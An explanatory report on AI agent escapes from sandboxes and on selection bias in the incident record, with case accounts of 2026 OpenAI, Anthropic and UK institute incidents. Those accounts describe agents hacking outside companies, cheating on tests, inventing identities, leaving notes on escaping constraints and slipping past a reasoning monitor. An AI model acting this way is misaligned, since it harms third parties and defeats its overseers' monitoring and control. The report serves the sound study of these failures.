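# Why observable AI escape events tend to be the failed ones

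## What counts as an AI escape and how forecasters use past ones

An AI escape happens when an AI agent acts outside the limits its operators set, for example by accessing computer systems they meant to keep off-limits. It counts as an escape even if the agent did not intend to get out. Developers and government testers disclosed a series of escapes in 2025 and 2026. In the best-known one, in July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Forecasters use lists of past escapes to estimate how likely another one is and how it would end, but these lists can include only the escapes that someone noticed.

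### Agents, sandboxes and evaluation runs

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by itself on a user's behalf. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts it with a chatbot, which responds to questions or instructions. Inside an agent, an AI model writes a command, and a surrounding program executes it and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. This cycle repeats until the task ends or someone intervenes. The commands can open web pages, send email or run code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University whom Anadolu interviewed for *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, considers agents' defining feature to be that they keep working after the human has stepped away.

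A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. It is typically a simulated computer with its own files and a network rule that blocks or filters traffic to the internet. This barrier is made of ordinary software and settings, so it can have bugs or setup mistakes. Operators also tell the agent what it may not do, but nothing physical enforces those limits.

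An evaluation run is one attempt by an agent at a test task, from start to finish. Developers use evaluations to measure what a model can do. In a cyber evaluation, the task is often to break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". Developers do many of these runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs from its own evaluations in the summer of 2026. Evaluation conditions are also unusual. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) compares the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that summer. In all of them, the testers had disabled some safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some path to the internet.

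Some real cases do not fit the definition of an escape neatly. The UK institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs they took actions online that it had not sanctioned. One agent invented online identities to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute said the agent had not directly escaped the secure test environment, but the agent had gone outside the limits on its conduct, so the case counts as an escape here. Anthropic's case is stranger because Claude's prompts described a simulation with no internet access, while a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The agents went beyond a limit that the operators wrongly believed was in place and entered the live systems of three organisations. This also counts as an escape, whatever the agents believed about their surroundings.

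Other cases don't count as escapes, or only barely do. An Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and it hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place. The agent broke the gym's limits, but it is unclear whether the man had set any. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that an OpenAI agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, which is closer to a plan than an attempt. Anyone who keeps a list of escapes has to decide whether to include cases like these, and those decisions change the count.

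### Loss of control

Writers often use "escape" and "loss of control" for the same events, but the terms differ. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for any situation where people cannot count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or halt it. The UN General Assembly established the panel of 40 experts in 2025. An agent that gets out of its sandbox and halts as soon as an engineer tells it to has escaped, but its operators may still be able to stop it reliably. An agent that has never misbehaved would meet the panel's definition if nobody could stop it.

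Definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes a hypothetical state in which the system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. It also cites a US Senate bill of September 2025 that would count a system as out of control if it merely operates beyond its intended scope, a standard that nearly every escape meets. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, grades events by damage. A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events, while "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible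 to contain.

Much of the public disagreement about 2026 depends on which of these meanings the speaker has in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and pointed to the OpenAI agents. Thickstun said that the scenario in which humans can no longer control AI had not come to pass. Both can be right, because they are using different meanings. Eurasia Review's op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* distinguishes an unauthorised action from a failed intervention, and both from a system that no one can bring back under control. It places the recent disclosures at the less severe end of this range.

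IST contributes its own scale of warning levels, from 0 to 5, which borrows from the intelligence practice of deciding in advance which signs to watch for. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues name seven "indicators", behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal) and drift in behaviour over time. An "indication" is documented evidence that one of them has occurred. In the table, "production" means systems in real use.

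| Level | Name | Evidence that defines it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No observed indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together in one system; growing frequency or sophistication |
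| 4 | Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

In August 2026 IST placed that summer's incidents at Level 2 because they had reached production systems and shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. That placement is debatable because IST itself found three indicators in the UK case (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and the table lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4. But Level 4 also lists widespread incidents and measurable harm, and the UK institute found no resulting harm. It is not clear whether matching one Level 4 entry is enough to raise the level.

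For a forecaster, the larger difference between the panel's definition and IST's scale is that the panel's definition depends on whether people can stop a system, even if nobody has checked, while the IST levels, at least the lower ones, depend on what people have observed and documented. If several agents had escaped unnoticed, the correct level on the IST scale would still be Level 0.

### Four results, and three meanings of "failed"

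An attempt by an agent to act outside its limits can end in four ways. The examples are invented.

- Stopped attempt: the barrier holds. An agent with a spreadsheet to repair tries to download a tool from the open internet, the firewall refuses the connection, and the agent goes back to the spreadsheet.
- Temporary escape: the agent gets past the barrier, but later someone finds it, or it stops, or someone shuts it down. An agent comes across an administrator's password in a stray file and logs in to the payroll server. An engineer notices the login the next morning and cuts off its access.
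- Hidden escape: the agent gets past the barrier and nobody ever finds out. An agent uses a leaked card number to rent a server for the weekend, finishes its calculations there and deletes the files. The cardholder's bank puts the charge down to ordinary fraud.
- Open escape: people know that the agent is out and cannot stop it. Copies of an agent run on rented machines in a dozen countries, and new copies start up faster than investigators can close the old ones.

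An agent that gets out, completes its task and halts unnoticed fits two of these descriptions. It counts as a hidden escape because nobody can record it, but it becomes a temporary one if someone later finds it in the stored logs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a separate term, "rogue deployment", for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

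A commentator who says that every known escape has failed may mean that the barrier held, that someone found the agent, or that someone shut it down. One of these can easily happen without the others. At Hugging Face the barriers did not hold, and the escape failed only in the sense that people discovered it and stopped it. An agent can also be deleted before anyone discovers it, because evaluation runs end on schedule and the operators may delete the sandbox without checking what the agent did. People may also find an agent but be unable to shut it down, in which case the escape is still open.

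A failed escape may be poor evidence that the barrier was strong. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, earlier OpenAI models had met the same sandbox obstacle as the ones that reached Hugging Face, and had given up. The weakness was already there, but those models were not capable or persistent enough to exploit it.

None of the three meanings covers whether the agent achieved its goal. In one of the Anthropic runs, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems. The escape was temporary, but the package worked while it was online.

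### Questions, resolution and base rates

The UN panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel also notes that stopping the OpenAI agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones. Forecasters who want a probability have to estimate it from other evidence, usually past incidents.

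A forecasting question asks for the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as an AI agent escaping from a developer's test environment and reaching another company's systems during 2027. Forecasters give their probabilities while the question is open. After it closes, someone resolves it by ruling the outcome yes or no. The ruling follows resolution criteria, which the question's author writes in advance to prevent disputes about wording. In this example, the question might resolve yes if the developer, the affected company or a government body publicly confirms such an escape by 31 January 2028, and no otherwise. It would then resolve no even if an escape had happened but none of them had confirmed it by that date.

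A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per year, per run or per system, and forecasters use it as a starting point. It depends on what they choose to count. They can count the UK institute's cyber test as one incident, 10 runs, or 19 separate actions (17 by IST's count). The UK figures give a rate of about 8 per cent per run. Anthropic's review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or roughly one in 23,500. The two tests differed in set-up and in what qualified as a violation, and a forecaster who applies either rate to a new setting also adopts those choices. Wider definitions also change the count. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about 340 over the period, when IST was analysing three disclosures.

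The step from a list to a yearly probability is short. Suppose a forecaster has a list that covers three years and contains six events: two stopped attempts and four temporary escapes. Four escapes in three years is a rate of 1.33 a year. If escapes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is

P = 1 − e^(−rate) = 1 − e^(−1.33) ≈ 0.74,

or 74 per cent. If the question also counts stopped attempts, the rate is 2 a year and the probability about 86 per cent. A forecaster who expects twice as many agents to be in use next year might double the escape rate to 2.67, which gives 93 per cent. The assumption of a steady rate is plainly rough when the technology and its use are changing this fast, and forecasters treat the result as a first guess to adjust.

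Forecasters can also use the same list to estimate how the next escape will end. None of the four escapes became an open one, but four cases are too few to put the chance of that at zero. Laplace's rule of succession, often used in such cases, adds one to the number of times the outcome has occurred and two to the number of cases, which gives (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or one in six. At 1.33 escapes a year, that means 0.22 open escapes a year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least one in a given year.

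Both estimates rest on the four escapes that somebody found. If another four had stayed hidden in the same three years, the true rate would be twice the estimate and only half of all escapes would have ended in discovery, but the forecaster's list would be the same. This report examines the claim that people learn of an AI escape only when someone detects it, and that the public record may therefore overstate how often escapes fail and understate how often they happen.

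## The argument that successful escapes go unseen

The argument that the record misleads in this way runs as follows.

1. An escape enters the incident record only if someone detects it, attributes it to an AI agent and makes it public.
2. An escape that lasts usually depends on avoiding detection.
3. So lasting escapes are less likely than failed ones to enter the record.

If successful escapes are less likely to be seen, failures make up a larger share of recorded escape attempts than of all escape attempts. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect, which occurs when some cases are more likely than others to get into the data.

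This conclusion goes further than the claim that more escapes happen than are recorded. That claim needs only premise 1 and the modest assumption that people miss some escapes. To show that the record also exaggerates how often escapes fail, one has to show that people miss a larger share of lasting escapes than of failed ones. If they missed half of each, the recorded total would be half the true number, but the share of failures would be correct.

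### From event to record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database. The filters are meant for harms of every kind, from biased credit scores to fatal car crashes, but they also apply to escapes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Filter | What has to happen | How an escape can drop out |
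|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and is detectable | The operator deletes the sandbox without reading the logs |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | A company finds the break-in and blames a human hacker |
| Recording | Someone creates a record, and the record survives | An engineer blocks the agent's password but writes nothing down |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The developer decides to keep the case internal |
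| Capture | A database picks up the report | The only account is in a small trade newsletter that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The agent harmed nobody, and the database lists only harms |

The biases at these filters multiply. If one kind of event has an 80 per cent chance of passing each filter, about 26 per cent of such events reach the database. At 60 per cent per filter, fewer than 5 per cent do. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include mostly dramatic, sudden events that clearly involve AI and have English-speaking victims with the means to complain. They expect slow, subtle and hard-to-attribute harms to be left out. An agent that breaks into a well-known company would therefore be more likely to be included than one that quietly keeps using an old password. This gives premise 3 some support without any assumption about what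 the agents want.

The scope filter can exclude an escape that hurt nobody. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit news reports, accepts "near harm" events as well as harms. The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, and lists events that could plausibly have led to harm separately, as hazards. Someone who downloads only the OECD's incidents will therefore miss such an escape.

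More cases may go unseen because they are never disclosed than for any other reason. In September 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of AI security incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. Some were ordinary tests in which staff had pushed the models to misbehave. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* adds that Axios relied on unnamed sources and that many of the cases were not public. If the report is right, developers have detected far more incidents than outsiders can count. Reporting laws may not close this gap. California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, oblige a handful of developers to report loss-of-control events but do not require anyone to publish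 the reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Published accounts are often incomplete too. Of 59 public incidents listed by the security company Manifold, only 24 per cent came with a full explanation of the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026).

Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat a database count as a lower bound on the true number. They also warn against reading missing data as an absence of harm.

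### Bombers, unreported crimes and the treacherous turn

The best-known example of a selection effect comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald studied damage to American bombers. The planes that came back had more bullet holes in some places than in others. In the usual telling, Wald recommended armouring the places without holes, because planes hit there had crashed and nobody could inspect them, even though the obvious plan was to armour the places with holes. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that made it through a selection process is called survivorship bias.

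The bias is reversed for escapes, because people can study only the ones that somebody caught, whereas the bombers available for inspection were the ones that returned. Wald could also estimate how deadly the unseen hits had been, because the air force knew how many planes had taken off and how many were missing. Developers know how many evaluation runs they started, but not how many ended in an unnoticed escape.

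Writers on AI risk had already used the idea of survivorship bias in other arguments. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the argument that AI is probably safe because people overestimated the dangers of technologies now in everyday use. That sample contains only technologies that turned out to be safe. Another forum post, *we live in the luckiest timeline*, lists 57 laboratory leaks and 42 nuclear close calls and warns readers to account for survivorship bias when judging the risks, presumably because nobody could have compiled the list if one of them had ended humanity. The argument about escapes requires only that some agents go unnoticed, not that a disaster leaves no observers.

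Criminologists have the same problem with crimes missing from official statistics, which they call the "dark figure". The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who discussed it in the 1830s, thought recorded crime was still useful for comparisons if the ratio between recorded and unrecorded crime stayed roughly constant. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar assumption when they prefer trends to totals, since a stable bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods. That assumption looks doubtful for escapes in 2026. OpenAI announced a new system for disclosing incidents that autumn, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, and Anthropic had searched its old runs over the summer. A rise in recorded escapes could simply mean that companies were looking harder and publishing more.

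Criminologists later counted crimes missing from police records by asking random samples of people whether anyone had robbed or assaulted them. This works because people know when they have been robbed. But a company may not know that an AI agent used its server without permission for a weekend, so a survey of companies would miss some of the escapes that the police and the press had missed.

A third source of the argument is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, an AI whose goals conflict with human goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would shut it down if it didn't. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it openly pursues its own goals. Bostrom concluded that good behaviour during testing is poor evidence of safety, since a dangerous AI with enough foresight would behave well too.

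This gives a capable agent a reason to avoid notice, which supports premise 2. But Bostrom's scenario differs from the argument about escapes because his AI does not try anything until it expects to win, so it would not produce a string of failed attempts. The agents of 2026 did produce one, which we would not expect if they had all been waiting for the right moment. Some more capable agent could still be waiting, but the failed escapes are not evidence that it is.

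### A version that is true by definition

If a successful escape means one that nobody ever finds, then every escape on record is a failure by definition. This would be true whether there had been a million hidden escapes or none, so a forecaster learns nothing from it. Similarly, every tax evader known to the authorities has been caught, but that doesn't show how many others there are.

The argument makes an empirical claim only if its definition of success doesn't depend on whether anyone detects the escape. For example, an escape might count as successful if the agent finished what it escaped to do, or if it still had access to outside systems 30 days after its run should have ended. Whether people detect such escapes less often than others is then an open question.

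Whether successful escapes go unseen may depend on what counts as success. If success means completing the intended task, the record arguably contains successes, because the malicious package that Claude published during one of Anthropic's tests ran on real systems. If success means lasting for a month or more, an escape has to avoid detection for at least that long or survive being detected. The argument is more plausible under this definition, but the agent could still be found later, so an escape missing from this year's record may appear in next year's.

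The version of the argument that is true by definition can mislead because it is so convincing. A reader who accepts that hidden escapes cannot appear in the record may then assume that there are many of them, which the definition does not support.

### Does a lasting escape have to stay hidden?

An agent runs on computers that someone owns and pays for, and it usually needs passwords or keys that someone issued. An owner who finds the agent can switch off the machine and cancel the keys, so a known agent lasts only if people are unable or unwilling to do this.

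If they can't, it is an open escape, which would be conspicuous. It would count as an emergency, the top level on Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' warning scale. Companies would lose systems, customers would complain and journalists would hear about it. The lack of any recorded case is therefore fairly good evidence that none has happened, and the argument about unseen successes does little to weaken it. A government might suppress news of an open escape for reasons of national security, as Mengesha and colleagues say happens with terrorism-related incidents, but it would have to hide an event that was still doing damage in many places.

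Because no open escape has been seen, a forecaster can be fairly confident that there is none today, but less confident that no escape is in its early stages. An escape could stay hidden for its first few weeks and become open after that. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on warning shots likewise expects loss of control to develop gradually, without "blinking red lights".

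Another objection to premise 2 is that many agents don't try to hide, or do it poorly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. In 25, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44. According to The Indian Express, some agents at OpenAI in July explored ways to alter or conceal parts of what they were doing, but investigators still reconstructed much of it.

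This is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it seems, because METR could list only incidents that somebody had caught. An agent that successfully wiped its logs would probably not be among the 44. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

An agent can also stay hidden without trying if nobody is watching it in real time, as in the incidents of summer 2026. But if discovery depends only on whether an engineer happens to open the right log file, lasting and failed escapes go unnoticed at about the same rate. The record then undercounts escapes, but the proportion of each kind is roughly right.

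The record exaggerates how often escapes fail only if successful escapes are also harder to see. The most likely reason for this is capability, because a more capable agent is more likely both to get past the barrier and to avoid setting off an alarm. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. If so, the record becomes less representative with each new generation of agents.

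However, a more successful agent can also be easier to notice, because it usually touches more systems. If it copies itself into ten companies' networks, ten security teams have a chance to spot it, whereas an agent that gets no further than one forgotten server may go unnoticed. Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between an agent that spreads and one that stays in one place.

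### Failures that go unrecorded

The argument also depends on failures being recorded, but many are not, especially attempts that were stopped. When a firewall blocks a connection and the agent goes back to its task, the only trace may be one line among thousands in a log. Since nobody was harmed and no outside company has to be told, there is little to report.

Mengesha and colleagues describe this problem with human hackers: "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". This was one reason they could not say whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more or less harmful. The problem also arises with AI agents. While testing models that companies had shared with it, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it catalogued the 18 incidents it found most interesting. It said that there had probably also been unsuccessful attempts to cheat, but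 it did not count them, even though it was looking for misbehaviour.

Some near misses get published, such as the unused email-copying scripts that the Hindustan Times reported. But OpenAI chose to disclose that case, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases it has not disclosed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that agents make 1,000 escape attempts. The barriers stop 900 of them, 80 become temporary escapes and 20 stay hidden. Companies publish 9 of the stopped attempts and 40 of the temporary escapes. In these 49 published cases, people eventually found every agent that got out or saw it stop, but in reality they missed one in five. The argument is right that the record omits these hidden escapes. But the record also omits most of the stopped attempts, so the barriers seem to have held in only 9 of 49 cases, or 18 per cent, when they really held in 90 per cent. A forecaster who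 took the record at face value would overestimate people's ability to find escaped agents and underestimate how well sandboxes work.

So the conclusion should be limited to agents that get past the barrier. Those that people find are likely to make up a larger share of recorded escapes than of actual escapes. If "failure" instead means that the barrier held, the record may well contain too few failures.

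### Whether anything could refute the argument

Critics can object that no evidence could count against the argument. Its supporters can say that the agents hid well if nobody finds a hidden escape, and that there must be more if somebody finds one.

Intelligence agencies have long dealt with this kind of reasoning, and they have made mistakes in both directions. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) describes how American agencies tried to detect deception by foreign governments. From the late 1940s the Soviet Union built deep underground command centres, including two near Chekov and Sharapovo outside Moscow, and disguised them as research facilities. The disguise fooled the analysts who studied overhead images. In the early 1980s a US Air Force team worked out what the sites were for by looking for anomalies and changes across ten years of images. Anyone who suspected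 a hidden bunker there in 1975 would have been right but would have had almost no evidence.

James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, made the opposite mistake. Suspicions of a Soviet "master plot" surrounded the case of Yuri Nosenko, a defector, for a decade. Bruce attributes the excesses of those years to an exaggerated belief that Soviet deception was everywhere. Because of those excesses, CIA officers who had lived through the Angleton period later resisted calls to pay more attention to deception, at about the time the Air Force team was exposing the bunkers.

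A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find something. William Casey, who ran the CIA in the 1980s, told his analysts that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is wrong as a general rule. According to the CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations*, he was talking about the Soviet role in international terrorism, and this was his standard for keeping a sensitive issue under consideration.

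Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a set of logs contains an unnoticed escape. A reviewer then searches the logs and finds nothing. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of catching such an escape, the forecaster's probability should fall to about 9 per cent. If it had a 10 per cent chance, the probability should fall only to about 47 per cent.

This is the best reply to the critics. The argument is that when monitoring is poor, finding no escapes is only weak evidence that there were none. It does not show that hidden escapes exist. In both versions of the example the forecaster's probability went down, and a failure to find anything should never raise it. Someone who started out thinking that hidden escapes were rare can accept the whole argument and still think so. Showing that they exist takes other evidence, such as an old escape discovered in stored logs,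 because people who overlooked one escape for months may have overlooked others.

Investigators can also test parts of the argument with a retrospective review, in which they search stored logs for escapes that nobody noticed at the time and compare them with those that staff caught as they happened. If the argument is right, the overlooked escapes should have lasted longer or got further. If the two groups look alike, people are missing escapes more or less at random, and the record is incomplete but not biased towards failures. If thorough reviews keep finding nothing, there is less reason to think the record is incomplete at all.

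Reviews of this kind cannot find an agent that left no trace in any log. A supporter could answer every review that finds nothing by saying that the real escapes left no trace. The critics' objection would then be fair, because the claim would be as hard to refute as Angleton's master plot.

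## How the known escapes were found

For many of the 2026 escapes, a company, a government or a journalist has published at least part of the story of how the escape was discovered. These accounts make it possible to test the argument roughly, by comparing escapes that people noticed at the time with ones they overlooked for months. They also help to show which kinds of event get published at all.

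### Hugging Face noticed the intruders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI attributes this mainly to an unreleased research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), a preprint that compares 22 public incidents, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication and about 700 in the intrusion. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and The Indian Express calls the effort "botched". They also compromised four accounts at four other companies, including the New York firm Modal.

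Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the dates, citing unnamed sources and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent tried to break out of its test environment around 9 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face contained it, called the FBI, and on 16 July published a blog post saying that "an autonomous AI agent system" had hacked it. Two of the sources said OpenAI realised only after this post that its own agent was responsible. OpenAI staff found the clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first discussed the incident on or around 20 July. OpenAI (2026) announced it the next day.

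An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that this account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI's August technical report gives 20 July as the day the company found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which is consistent with staff having spotted the first clues over the weekend. On either account, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told the public before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own.

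Each company had part of the evidence needed to identify the escape. Hugging Face had seen the break-in and recognised that an AI agent was behind it, apparently without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI had logs of what its agents had done but had not read them in time. Four people familiar with its training practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. OpenAI might have needed much longer to connect the break-in with its own test if the agents had broken into a company that mistook them for human hackers or kept quiet. This is a guess, because Reuters could not establish what led OpenAI to go through its logs.

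Reuters' sources also described earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Monitoring systems had also been disconnected in some earlier tests, but Reuters does not say who or what disconnected them. If agents did, that would be a serious exception to METR's finding that no agent in its 44 documented cases had effectively disabled a monitor. Reuters could not link either sign to the July escape.

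### Anthropic searched its old logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own. It began reviewing its cyber evaluations on 23 July, halted all cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found the three incidents described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest of these dated from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, and disclosed it in a later assessment. An outside partner, the testing company Irregular, had built all the evaluations involved, and each time a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

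| Claude model | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data | The agent recognised that the company was real and carried on; nobody intervened |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on a security company's malware scanner, and used credentials from the scanner to get into that company's database | The package registry, PyPI, removed the package automatically after about an hour; nobody stopped the agent |
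| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The agent concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had failed to abort its task | Nobody intervened |

Anthropic began notifying the three organisations in the July disclosure on 27 July, but could at first reach only two. Neither had noticed anything before Anthropic told them of the break-ins.

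In the Mythos 5 case, PyPI's security systems removed the package, but nobody seems to have traced it to an AI agent until Anthropic read its own transcripts. The event passed detection but stalled at attribution, two of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

All of these escapes were hidden until Anthropic looked, and they "failed" only in that people eventually found them. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and most presumably ended because the evaluation ended.

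The January case is odd because the agent tried to stop. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Bouke, the agent used a command that should have aborted the task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and the agent then "attempted to give up seven more times". Anthropic's first search missed the case. It relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic came across this set while assembling transcripts to share with METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

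Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the agents seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In the later assessment, it withdrew much of that explanation. Anthropic now thinks that its models reasoned in a biased way, disregarding evidence that the internet was real, and acted recklessly to complete the task. It also found that Claude never tried to hide what it had done.

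Even so, when Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the July incidents, one set of monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident. These monitors review an agent's written reasoning after the fact. The agent had kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. The same set caught the other incidents, and monitors that watch an agent live and can block it caught the behaviour reliably. Mythos 5 is the case that worries Anthropic most, so the miss gives some support to the idea that the worst escapes are the hardest to see. The support is weak because it comes from a single incident, which a different kind of monitor would have caught. The miss also suggests that an agent can mislead a monitor without trying to.

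Nearly everything known about these four incidents comes from Anthropic. METR has agreed to investigate them independently for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic is separate from this investigation and concerns the use of AI in Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

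### OpenAI's review kept finding more

OpenAI's search of its own logs has taken much longer than Anthropic's and has found more. On 31 July, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that it had already found other escapes. One of them said these were limited and that none of the agents was thought to have left OpenAI's network, The Indian Express reported.

Later finds did involve outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, another Reuters report, cites a person who estimated that by mid-September OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents of agents acting in undesirable ways. On 25 September the company said its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users that it had been using as training data. Most had since come down, and OpenAI was pressing the hosting sites to remove the rest. By then the company, outside researchers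 and the Australian prime minister had together made public more than 15 incidents connected to OpenAI.

By 26 September, the date of the latest count, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The number of escapes may be lower, because a single escape can affect several organisations, as the one at Hugging Face did, and some notices may concern agents that never got past a barrier. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that in some cases models "used internet access in unintended ways" or lacked the ideal restrictions. OpenAI expects its review of roughly 50 petabytes of data to take months.

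So far, the overlooked escapes do not seem to have gone further than the one that people noticed quickly. OpenAI still calls the Hugging Face incident the most severe case it has identified. About 700 agents took part, they reached at least five outside companies, and the main victim found them within days. In each of Anthropic's cases, one agent used mostly basic techniques, and nobody noticed for weeks or months. This pattern is the reverse of what the argument about unseen successes predicts, and it fits the objection that an agent that touches more systems gives more people a chance to spot it.

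The comparison is far from a fair test, because it includes only one large escape and OpenAI has not finished its review. A log review is also more likely to find cases that left clear traces. Anthropic, for instance, first filtered its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed an agent that left none.

The long delays probably resulted more from the lack of live monitoring than from concealment. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had real-time monitoring but had not applied it to these evaluations because of a misunderstanding with its partner.

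### Outsiders, and one case caught in progress

Some cases became public through people outside the company whose agent had escaped. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar on 7 September 2026, described agents that had taken over a German-language wiki. This appears to be a case that Bouke lists, in which several agents in an OpenAI training run in May used a dormant public wiki as a message board. According to the headline, OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks before the public did, so a decision about disclosure kept it out of the incident record. OpenAI called the incident a "misalignment".

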